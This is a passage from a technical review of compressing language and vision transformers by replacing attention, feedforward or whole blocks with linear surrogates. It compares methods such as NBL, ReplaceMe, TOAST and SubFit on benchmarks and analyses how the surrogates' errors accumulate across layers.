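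NBL also adds the layer's input to its output before calculating the correlations. This favours layers that add little to the stream, however nonlinear they are, for the same reason that Razzhigaev and colleagues found linearity scores of 0.99. When Erdogan and colleagues replaced 12 layers of Mistral-7B, the model's average benchmark score was 68.3 if they ranked the layers once, in the original model, and 63.6 if they replaced them in several rounds and updated the bounds between rounds.

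### How much the maps add to deletion

In Mistral-7B, NBL replaced the same attention layers that another method deleted, whether the number was 8, 12 or 16. The difference between their scores therefore comes from the linear maps alone. The table gives average accuracy on eight question-answering benchmarks. The original model scores 70.2, and random guessing would score about 34.

| Attention layers removed | Deleted | Replaced with linear maps |
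|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| 16 | 52.9 | 58.8 |

Replacing 8 layers with linear maps scores 0.6 points higher than deleting them. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so this difference could be chance. The score of 70.0 is high mostly because deleting these layers does little harm. The maps recover about half of the loss from deletion with 12 layers and a third with 16. Scores on some tasks fall much more than the average. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects where guessing scores 25, the model's score fell from 65.3 to 33.0 with 16 linear maps.

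Replacing 8 whole blocks of Mistral-7B lowered the average score to 59.4, and deleting 8 blocks lowered it to 56.2. Replacing 12 attention layers made the model almost as fast as replacing 8 blocks and gave an average of 68.3, so in this model it is better to replace attention layers than whole blocks.

Among the attention-layer replacements, the maps helped most in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 attention layers. Replacing 54 of them gave an average score of 65.4, compared with 48.3 after deletion and 76.0 for the original model. Four of the 54 layers differed between the two methods, so the maps may not account for the whole gap.

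These comparisons don't separate the effect of the matrix W from that of the constant b. Replacing each layer with its average output would show the effect of b alone. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 16 replaced layers, fine-tuning the maps raised the average score only from 56.8 to 58.2, while the original model scored 63.6. Most of the remaining loss may therefore be impossible to recover with any linear map that processes one token at a time.

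Erdogan and colleagues' perplexity results suggest that NBL is sensitive to the choice of calibration dataset, although they describe it as stable. They calibrated on web text (C4) or Wikipedia (WikiText-2), removed 8 attention layers, and tested on both datasets.

| Calibration text | Test text | Mistral-7B, deleted | Mistral-7B, linear | Llama-3.1-8B, deleted | Llama-3.1-8B, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
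| C4 | C4 | 9.20 | 9.08 | 11.35 | 11.37 |
| WikiText-2 | WikiText-2 | 6.81 | 5.59 | 7.39 | 7.18 |
| C4 | WikiText-2 | 6.81 | 7.33 | 7.48 | 9.57 |
| WikiText-2 | C4 | 9.20 | 9.85 | 11.40 | 12.22 |

Deletion gave lower perplexity than the linear maps whenever the calibration and test texts came from different sources. For Mistral-7B calibrated on C4, both methods removed the same layers, so the maps themselves must have raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 6.81 to 7.33.

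### ReplaceMe: one map for a run of blocks

In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) replaced several consecutive blocks with a single linear map. They remove the run of n blocks whose input and output states have the smallest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them).

The map acts on the last feedforward layer before the run. Let M be that layer's output, Y the residual stream to which it is added, and L the state at the end of the run, with one row per token. ReplaceMe looks for a matrix T such that

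Y + MT ≈ L

If T is the identity matrix, this is plain deletion. The least-squares solution is

T = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ(L − Y)

A feedforward layer ends by multiplying its neurons' activations by an output matrix W_D. Replacing W_D with W_D·T, which has the same size, applies the map T without adding parameters or computation. But T transforms only M and leaves Y unchanged, so it can't use the information in Y to predict what the missing blocks would have added.

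A second version of ReplaceMe minimizes cosine distance instead of squared error. This has no closed-form solution, so Shopkhoev and colleagues use gradient descent. To save memory, they compare MT with L − Y instead of the complete states, and they report that this simplification makes almost no difference in practice. Doubling T doesn't change the angle between MT and L − Y, so the simplified objective doesn't determine how much the layer should add to the stream. The size of T then depends on how the optimization starts and proceeds.

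The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct at 25% compression, without retraining. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks, as a share of the original model's.

| Method | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 | 100% |
| Deletion | 2,217 | 82.5% |
| ReplaceMe, least squares | 20.2 | 89.9% |
| ReplaceMe, cosine | 15.9 | 90.9% |

The linear map affects perplexity far more than accuracy. A model with a perplexity of 2,217 can hardly predict text, yet it retains 82.5% of the original model's accuracy. One reason is that the benchmarks offer only a few answers to choose from, so random guessing would retain roughly half of that accuracy. The best perplexity, 15.9, is still five times the original. At 50% compression, average accuracy was only 38.6%, and Shopkhoev and colleagues say such high compression requires retraining.

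At moderate compression, ReplaceMe can perform about as well as methods that retrain the model. On Llama 2 7B at 25% compression, the cosine version retained 92.5% of the original score, compared with 92.0% for the best of five retrained alternatives.

The least-squares version's performance also depends on the calibration data. It retained 89.6% of the model's accuracy when calibrated on instructions with answers, but only 80.5% when calibrated on web text, which is less than deletion retained. Calibrating on the model's own answers gave lower perplexity than the instruction data (13.6 against 21.2) but slightly lower accuracy. The best calibration data therefore depends on whether the model will mainly predict text or answer questions.

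### TOAST on vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *TOAST*, Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) used 500 training images to fit a linear map from the output of one block to the output of a later one, and removed the blocks between them. They applied the same map to every token. They then trained a new linear classifier on the final states, and this classifier could partly adapt to the map's errors.

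The table compares the linear maps against deletion, which the study calls the identity transformation. It gives accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 image classes. Block numbers start at 0.

| Model | Blocks removed | Original | Deleted | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-B | 6 | 74.5% | 28.8% | 73.0% |
| DINO-B | 1 and 3 | 74.5% | 13.3% | 70.8% |
| DINO-B | 1 to 4 | 74.5% | 3.6% | 27.7% |
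| DeiT-S | 1 | 73.9% | 64.0% | 62.3% |
| DeiT-S | 11 | 73.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| ViT-L | 18 to 23 | 78.6% | 66.8% | 66.9% |

Block 6 of DINO-B isn't redundant, because deleting it ruins the model, yet a linear map can replace it. Its effect on the information the classifier uses must therefore be nearly linear. Cannistraci and colleagues attribute their results to redundancy between blocks, which fits block 11 of DeiT-S better, since that block is close to redundant. For the last six blocks of ViT-L, a linear map does no better than deletion, and for block 1 of DeiT-S it does slightly worse.

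The blocks that could be replaced differed between model families but were much the same across datasets. DeiT models were most sensitive to replacing their first blocks, and DINO models to replacing their last. The loss in accuracy, however, depended on the task. Replacing the last six blocks of ViT-L lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points on ImageNet but by less than 2 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

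The researchers also tried small neural networks in place of the linear maps. For the last six blocks of ViT-L, these scored 57.6% and 65.0% on ImageNet, below the linear map's 66.9%. The researchers conclude that a linear map is sufficient in most settings. But they trained the small networks for only 300 steps on 500 images, so the networks may have scored lower because they were poorly trained, and the result doesn't show that the blocks are linear.

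### SubFit: choosing attention and feedforward layers separately

ReplaceMe removes complete blocks in one consecutive run. Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026), in *From Layers to Submodules*, dropped both restrictions. Their method, SubFit, chooses attention layers and feedforward layers separately, anywhere in the model, and gives each one its own surrogate:

g ⊙ x + b + (x − μ)U

The vector g rescales each entry of the input x, μ is the average input, b is a constant fitted to the average output, and the matrix U mixes the entries. SubFit limits U to rank 256 for attention layers and 4,096 for feedforward layers. To save parameters, it writes each feedforward layer's U as VᵀW and shares V among all the replaced feedforward layers.

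The limit on the feedforward surrogates has no effect because none of the tested models has more than 4,096 numbers in its hidden state. The surrogates are ordinary least-squares fits, apart from a tiny penalty on large coefficients. The lack of an effective limit also explains why sharing V changed perplexity by at most 0.02, since any matrix can be written as VᵀW when V is a complete set of perpendicular directions. Multiplying V and W together in advance would halve the computation in the feedforward surrogates.

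Cunegatti and colleagues compared SubFit with ReplaceMe and LLM-Streamline, which trains one new block to replace several consecutive blocks. All methods used the same calibration data. The table gives perplexity relative to the original model, averaged over five base models, and the share of accuracy retained, averaged over five instruction-tuned models.

| Method | Perplexity, 12.5% removed | 25% | 37.5% | Accuracy, 12.5% removed | 25% | 37.5% |
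|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubFit | 1.40× | 2.42× | 5.76× | 93.4% | 84.6% | 73.9% |
| ReplaceMe, least squares | 1.58× | 4.67× | 11.45× | 92.7% | 81.5% | 70.8% |
| ReplaceMe, cosine | 1.51× | 4.34× | 22.28× | 93.2% | 81.5% | 70.9% |
| LLM-Streamline | 1.52× | 6.61× | 12.44× | 93.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |

SubFit's advantage grows as more layers are replaced, and it seems to depend on choosing scattered layers. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, average perplexity was 32.0 with separate surrogates for a consecutive run of layers, 26.1 with one map for a whole run, and 24.2 with SubFit's scattered surrogates.

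The accuracy figures exclude GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several written steps to solve. The original models solved between 51% and 84% of them. With 25% of layers removed, no method exceeded 5% on four of the five models, and ReplaceMe did best on the fifth, at 16.7%. Cunegatti and colleagues report GSM8K separately because its scores vary with the wording of the prompt and are unstable under compression, but wording is unlikely to explain a fall from 84% to 3%. The retained accuracy of 84.6% is therefore weak evidence that the compressed models can still write out a long answer.

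The study's comparison with deletion overstates the benefit of the surrogates. Removing a quarter of the attention and feedforward layers from Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity on Wikipedia to about 11,000, while replacing them with surrogates gave 16.6. But SubFit had chosen the feedforward layers partly because surrogates fitted them well, not because the model could do without them. A fairer test pairs each approach with whichever of two selection rules works better for it. The table gives Wikipedia perplexity with a quarter of one type of layer removed.

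| Model | Original | Attention deleted | Attention replaced | Feedforward deleted | Feedforward replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.8 | 10.1 | 9.5 | 45.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 | 36.7 | 24.1 | 23.6 | 19.1 |

The surrogates still help in every case, but by at most a factor of about three. In Llama-3.2-3B they help mainly in feedforward layers, which fits the small gains over deletion in Mistral-7B's attention layers. In Qwen3-4B they help attention layers more.

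### Savings in parameters, computation and memory

While a language model generates text, each attention layer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. For long texts, this cache can take up more memory than the weights. A linear map needs no keys or values, so replacing an attention layer with one eliminates that layer's cache. Replacing a feedforward layer saves parameters and computation but doesn't shrink the cache.

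The parameter savings for the language models below are estimates based on their layer sizes. Speeds are relative to the original model, and the tests used prompts of different lengths.

| Method and model | Removed | Parameters saved | Speed on prompt | Speed of generation | Cached memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBL, Mistral-7B | 12 of 32 attention layers | 4% | 1.28× | 1.27× | 37.5% |
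| ReplaceMe, Llama-3.2-3B | 7 of 28 blocks | 22% | 1.37× | 1.33× | 25% |
| SubFit, Llama-3.2-3B | 7 of 28 attention and 7 of 28 feedforward layers | 19% | 1.18× | 1.12× | 25% |

NBL saves few parameters because most of Mistral-7B's weights are in its feedforward layers, and each map adds about 17 million weights. It helps most with long texts. With 64 texts of 4,096 tokens each, the cache shrinks from 32 GB to 20 GB. The speedup in processing the prompt also grows with length, because the computation in attention rises with the square of the number of tokens. TOAST's vision transformers process a whole image at once and keep no cache. Replacing the last six blocks of ViT-L removed 23% of its parameters and 25% of its computation, and let it process 28% more images per second.

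SubFit's surrogates take time to run, so whether it compares well with ReplaceMe depends on whether the goal is speed or memory. If ReplaceMe's time savings are proportional to the number of blocks removed, removing 4 of the 28 blocks in Llama-3.2-3B would roughly match the speed SubFit reaches by removing a quarter of the layers. At that speed, ReplaceMe's cosine version multiplies perplexity by 1.57 and SubFit multiplies it by 2.11, so ReplaceMe seems the better choice for speed. SubFit is better for saving cached memory, because when both remove a quarter of the layers, ReplaceMe multiplies perplexity by 2.77, compared with SubFit's 2.11.

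## How errors accumulate when several layers are replaced

The damage to a compressed model tends to grow faster than the number of layers replaced. When Cunegatti and colleagues replaced 12.5% of the attention and feedforward layers, average perplexity rose to 1.40 times the original. If each replaced layer multiplied perplexity by the same factor, replacing three times as many would raise it to 1.40³ = 2.74 times the original, but the measured figure was 5.76. This is partly because compression methods replace the easiest layers first, and partly because later surrogates receive states that earlier ones have already changed.

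### The error recursion

Suppose a block of the original network receives the state h and adds f(h) to it. In the replacement model, the state at the same point is ĥ, and a linear surrogate adds s(ĥ). The error so far is e = ĥ − h, and the error after the block is

e + s(ĥ) − f(h) = e + [f(ĥ) − f(h)] + [s(ĥ) − f(ĥ)]

The first bracket is the original block's response to the error. For a small error it is about Je, where J is the Jacobian of f at h. The second bracket is the surrogate's own error, r, at the shifted state ĥ. For block l, this gives

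eₗ₊₁ ≈ (I + Jₗ)eₗ + rₗ(ĥₗ)

The matrix I + Jₗ is the Jacobian of the whole block, including its residual connection. Blocks that are not replaced add no r term, but they still transform the error they receive.

Suppose each surrogate adds an error of length 0.05 and each block makes the incoming error 10% longer. If all the errors point in the same direction, their total after ten layers is 0.05 × (1.1¹⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 0.80. If the blocks didn't lengthen the errors, the total would be 0.50.

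| Growth per layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 2.86 |

If each error grows by a factor of 1.1 at each later layer, the first layer's error reaches 0.12 after ten layers, while the tenth layer's error is 0.05. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total after ten layers would be about 0.26 with this growth and 0.16 without it.

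Measurements on real networks show that errors can both grow and shrink as they pass through later layers. *Later Is Better* (2026) found that a 12-layer vision transformer amplified errors more the earlier they entered, with rank correlations between depth and amplification of −0.92 or lower. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected single-bit faults into language models and found that transformer layers can partly correct them. This result may not apply to surrogates, because those faults were isolated and a surrogate is slightly wrong on every token.

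*Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (Odema, De Micheli and colleagues, 2026) measured the total error in models with compressed weight matrices. In Llama-3.2-3B, the squared error was about 1% of the squared length of the states at layer 5 and 27% at layer 28, the last layer, so the error's length rose from about 10% of the state's length to 52%. If every layer added the same relative error in the same direction, 10% at layer 5 would become 56% by layer 28, so these figures could arise without existing error growing as it passes through later layers. But the states usually get longer with depth, which could hide growth in the absolute error.

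### Shifted inputs

A surrogate's own error also tends to increase under distribution shift, when its inputs no longer resemble its calibration data. The least-squares line for a ReLU with standard normal inputs, 0.5x + 0.399, has a mean squared error of 0.091. If earlier surrogates raise the average input from 0 to 1, the error of the same line rises to 0.194. A new line fitted to the shifted inputs would have an error of 0.043.

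The increase depends on how differently the surrogate and the block respond to a change. If A is the surrogate's matrix, then

r(ĥ) ≈ r(h) + (A − J)e

A surrogate can therefore have a small one-step error, r(h), and still do badly on shifted states because its matrix differs from the block's Jacobian. Substituting this expression into the recursion cancels J and leaves

eₗ₊₁ = (I + Aₗ)eₗ + rₗ(hₗ)

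This version is exact because the surrogate is affine. Across consecutive surrogates, how an error grows depends only on their matrices. The original blocks might have shrunk a large error, for instance through normalisation, but a linear map multiplies an error by the same factor whatever its size. This probably contributed to the drift of the linearised LSTM for sentiment classification. Similar effects may explain why output agreement was low for the 18-layer language model that had transcoders in every layer.

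### Salfati's experiments on Mistral 7B

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) fitted linear maps to what each block of Mistral 7B adds to the residual stream. R² rose with depth, from 0.17 for the first block to 0.93 for the last. Replacing the last block, which has 218 million parameters, with a linear map of 6.3 million parameters raised perplexity by 1.71 points, from a baseline of about 11. Removing only that block's feedforward layer raised perplexity by 3.05 points, so the map preserved a useful part of what the block does.

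Replacing five blocks raised perplexity by 151 points, and R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the five replacements. According to Salfati, this happens because errors add up through the residual connections and because each replacement shifts the inputs of later blocks, which makes those blocks harder to fit.

R² may have fallen simply because earlier blocks are less linear (block 25 has an R² of only 0.64). Salfati doesn't state the order of the replacements, but he probably started with the last block and worked backwards, because only that block has an R² near 0.94 in the original model. Each block would then still have received its original inputs when he fitted its surrogate, so distribution shift couldn't have lowered its R². Distribution shift could still have contributed to the rise in perplexity, because the surrogates for later blocks would have received changed states when the model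 ran.

Salfati also used a small calibration set, fitting maps with 4,096 inputs on only 8,192 tokens, and reported R² on those same tokens. Without a penalty on large coefficients, a regression with half as many inputs as examples explains about half the variance even when the target is pure noise. A reported R² of 0.60 could then correspond to a true R² of about 0.2, and the squared error on new text would be about twice that of the best linear map. Salfati did use a penalty, and the R² of 0.17 for the first block suggests that the penalty limited this effect. But he doesn't give its strength, and he measured perplexity on only 16 samples.

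Shopkhoev and colleagues got much better results with about a thousand times as much calibration data. They replaced eight blocks in each of two instruction-tuned models, using one linear map for all eight or dividing the blocks among several maps. The table gives perplexity on LAMBADA.

| Number of linear maps | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 16.1 |
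| 8 | 6.0 | 38.0 |

The two studies used different blocks, fitting methods and test text, so calibration data may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with Salfati's conclusion that linear replacement works only for single blocks. They also show that using more surrogates doesn't always increase the total error.

Shopkhoev and colleagues recommend about d² calibration tokens for a map with d inputs, or about 17 million tokens for these models. Linear regression should need far fewer, because each token provides one equation for every output, and each output has only d coefficients. By the textbook formula, 10d tokens, or about 41,000, would bring the squared error to within about 11% of the best linear map's. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the number needed is probably higher.

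### Small errors with large effects

The length of an error vector does not reliably predict how much damage it causes. Salfati projected GPT-2's states in blocks 3 to 8 onto the directions with the most variance and discarded the rest.

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

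A surrogate that reproduces 99.9% of the residual stream's variance could therefore still triple perplexity. The projection is an unfavourable case because it completely erases the discarded directions at several depths. A surrogate whose errors lay mostly along the high-variance directions might raise perplexity much less.

Salfati explains the result by defining a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. He found that sensitivity was roughly the same in all directions and concluded that importance must be widely spread. But if sensitivity is uniform, this formula makes importance as concentrated as variance. A more likely explanation is that a few tokens with very large states account for most of the variance. After block 3, two of the 768 directions contain 90% of the variance. Keeping only the leading directions would then preserve those few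 tokens and erase most of what distinguishes the others.

### Balogh's progressive replacement

Balogh let GPT-2 Medium adapt as he replaced its feedforward layers with linear surrogates. He started at layer 12 and worked outwards. After each replacement, he froze the surrogate and trained the rest of the model for 50 steps, with 200 more steps at the end.

| Layers replaced | Perplexity | Change |
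|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.17 | – |
| 1 | 24.79 | −8.8% |
| 2 | 24.65 | −9.3% |
| 4 | 25.97 | −4.4% |
| 5 | 27.17 | 0.0% |
| 8 | 32.78 | +20.6% |
| 12 | 46.71 | +71.9% |

Perplexity was 24.65 after two layers were replaced, and replacing three more raised it by 10%. Balogh concludes that five layers can become linear without worsening the model's predictions, but the baseline is the original model with no retraining, and training on Wikipedia text should by itself improve predictions of Wikipedia text.

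Replacing the layers gradually also gave no clear advantage. Replacing all twelve at once raised perplexity by 246%, but 300 training steps reduced the increase to 72%. The gradual method ended at the same level after 800 steps.

In a longer experiment, he replaced layers 10 to 13 and trained the rest of the model on up to 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives changes in perplexity relative to the original model.

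| Version | Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, before retraining | +17.9% | +36.7% |
| Linear, after 2,000 steps | −10.2% | +38.6% |
| Linear, after further training | −13.5% | not reported |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no surrogates | −14.8% | not reported |
| Gated mixture of surrogates and original layers | −17.3% | +19.7% |

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning casts doubt on Balogh's claim that these results confirm the nonlinear layers were "actively harmful". The model that kept those layers finished with a perplexity about 1.5% lower than the linear one.

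His claim rests on the gated version, which did better than ordinary fine-tuning. But this version keeps the original feedforward layers alongside the surrogates. On average, its gates gave the surrogates a weight of 64% and the original layers 36%. If the original layers were harmful, training could have reduced their weight to near zero. Instead, restoring them lowered perplexity by about 4% compared with the linear version.

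The training budgets may not match either. The gated model had 2,000 steps of ordinary training and another 3,000 in which only the gates changed. Balogh says the fine-tuned model had the same compute budget, but he doesn't say how many steps it was trained for. A better control would train gates that rescale the original layers, without any surrogates, for the same 5,000 steps.

He attributes the worse results on LAMBADA's fiction to training on Wikipedia. But the surrogates caused the initial damage, since perplexity on LAMBADA was already 36.7% above the original before any retraining. The first 200 steps of retraining reduced this gap to 23.7%, but it then grew again, perhaps because the model specialised in Wikipedia text. Without a LAMBADA score for the fine-tuned model, we can't separate the effect of the surrogates from that of the Wikipedia training.

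### Refitting on changed states

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to fit the surrogates in order, running the calibration data through each one and fitting the next to the resulting states. If the target is f(ĥ), the original block's output for the changed state, the surrogate imitates the block but doesn't correct the error from earlier surrogates. We can instead fit the surrogate so that the state after the block is as close as possible to the original network's, h + f(h), which also corrects some of that error. *AA-SVD* (2026), a method for compressing weight matrices, uses the original outputs as its target because adapting only to the changed inputs can let a model drift away from the original.

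Most tests of refitting come from other kinds of compression. Odema and colleagues compared compressed models with and without refitting at three compression levels. By their figures, refitting improved average accuracy in 15 of 24 comparisons. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 percentage point to a gain of 3.3, with an average gain of 0.7.

Correcting inherited errors can also increase the total error. For example, if a layer inherits an error of 0.05 and adds an error of −0.04, the total is 0.01, but removing the inherited error leaves −0.04. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, studied this problem for quantization, which rounds weights to a limited set of values. Guo proved that correction can't increase the mean squared output error of a linear network if the rounding errors are random, average to zero and meet certain other conditions. This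 guarantee doesn't hold for networks with ReLU. In tests on two language models with 8 billion parameters, correcting half of the inherited error always did better than no correction.

A least-squares surrogate avoids this problem at its own layer, because refitting finds the linear map with the smallest total squared error on the calibration data. The refitted map can still do worse on new text, or increase the error at the network's output because later layers amplify some directions more than others.

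### Training on the final output

Training the surrogates on the model's final output takes those later layers into account. *ViT-AdaLA* (2026) describes why matching each layer separately may not be enough. It replaced the attention in a vision transformer with linear attention, which needs less compute but is still nonlinear in the tokens. The errors of the individual layers added up to 0.35, but the error at the final output was 2.28 when all the layers were replaced. The two figures are on different scales, so their ratio doesn't show how much the error grew, but the result led the researchers to add a second training stage.

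Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced several blocks of Llama 2 7B with a single linear map, which raised the model's LAMBADA perplexity from 3.4 to 22.4. Further training of only the map on web text reduced it to 5.4, and training the whole model reduced it to 4.9. Both runs used 80,000 text sequences. Training the map alone therefore removed about three-quarters of the increase in log-perplexity, so much of the original loss came from how they had fitted the map rather than from its linearity.

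Training on outputs has two drawbacks. The surrogate no longer has to reproduce the hidden states, and it can overfit. Guo found that choosing correction strengths to reduce the whole network's loss on one set of texts did not reliably reduce the loss on new text.

Retraining the rest of the model, as Balogh did, can repair more of the damage. This may be acceptable for compression, but it changes the network that the surrogates are supposed to track.

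### Keeping critical layers

Leaving the most sensitive layers in place prevents some of the largest errors, but the position of these layers varies between models. The last block of Mistral 7B was the easiest to replace among the blocks Salfati reports. In Balogh's results, the feedforward layers that caused the most error when replaced were the last in GPT-2 Medium and the first in Pythia-2.8B.

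Deleting layers is an unreliable way to find the ones that are sensitive to replacement. Cunegatti and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which layers to remove. In five of eight cases, the better rule for deletion was not the better rule for replacement, although two of the five were ties under deletion. For the feedforward layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the rule that gave lower perplexity after deletion gave higher perplexity after replacement.

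The best layer to replace next can also change as replacements accumulate. Cunegatti and colleagues therefore replace the attention layers first, then choose feedforward layers using the states of the partly replaced model. They don't test this order separately. A more direct method would try replacing each remaining layer in the partly replaced model and choose the one that increases KL divergence least. Replacing 12 of 24 layers this way would take 222 trials, which is practical for a small model but compute-intensive for a large one.
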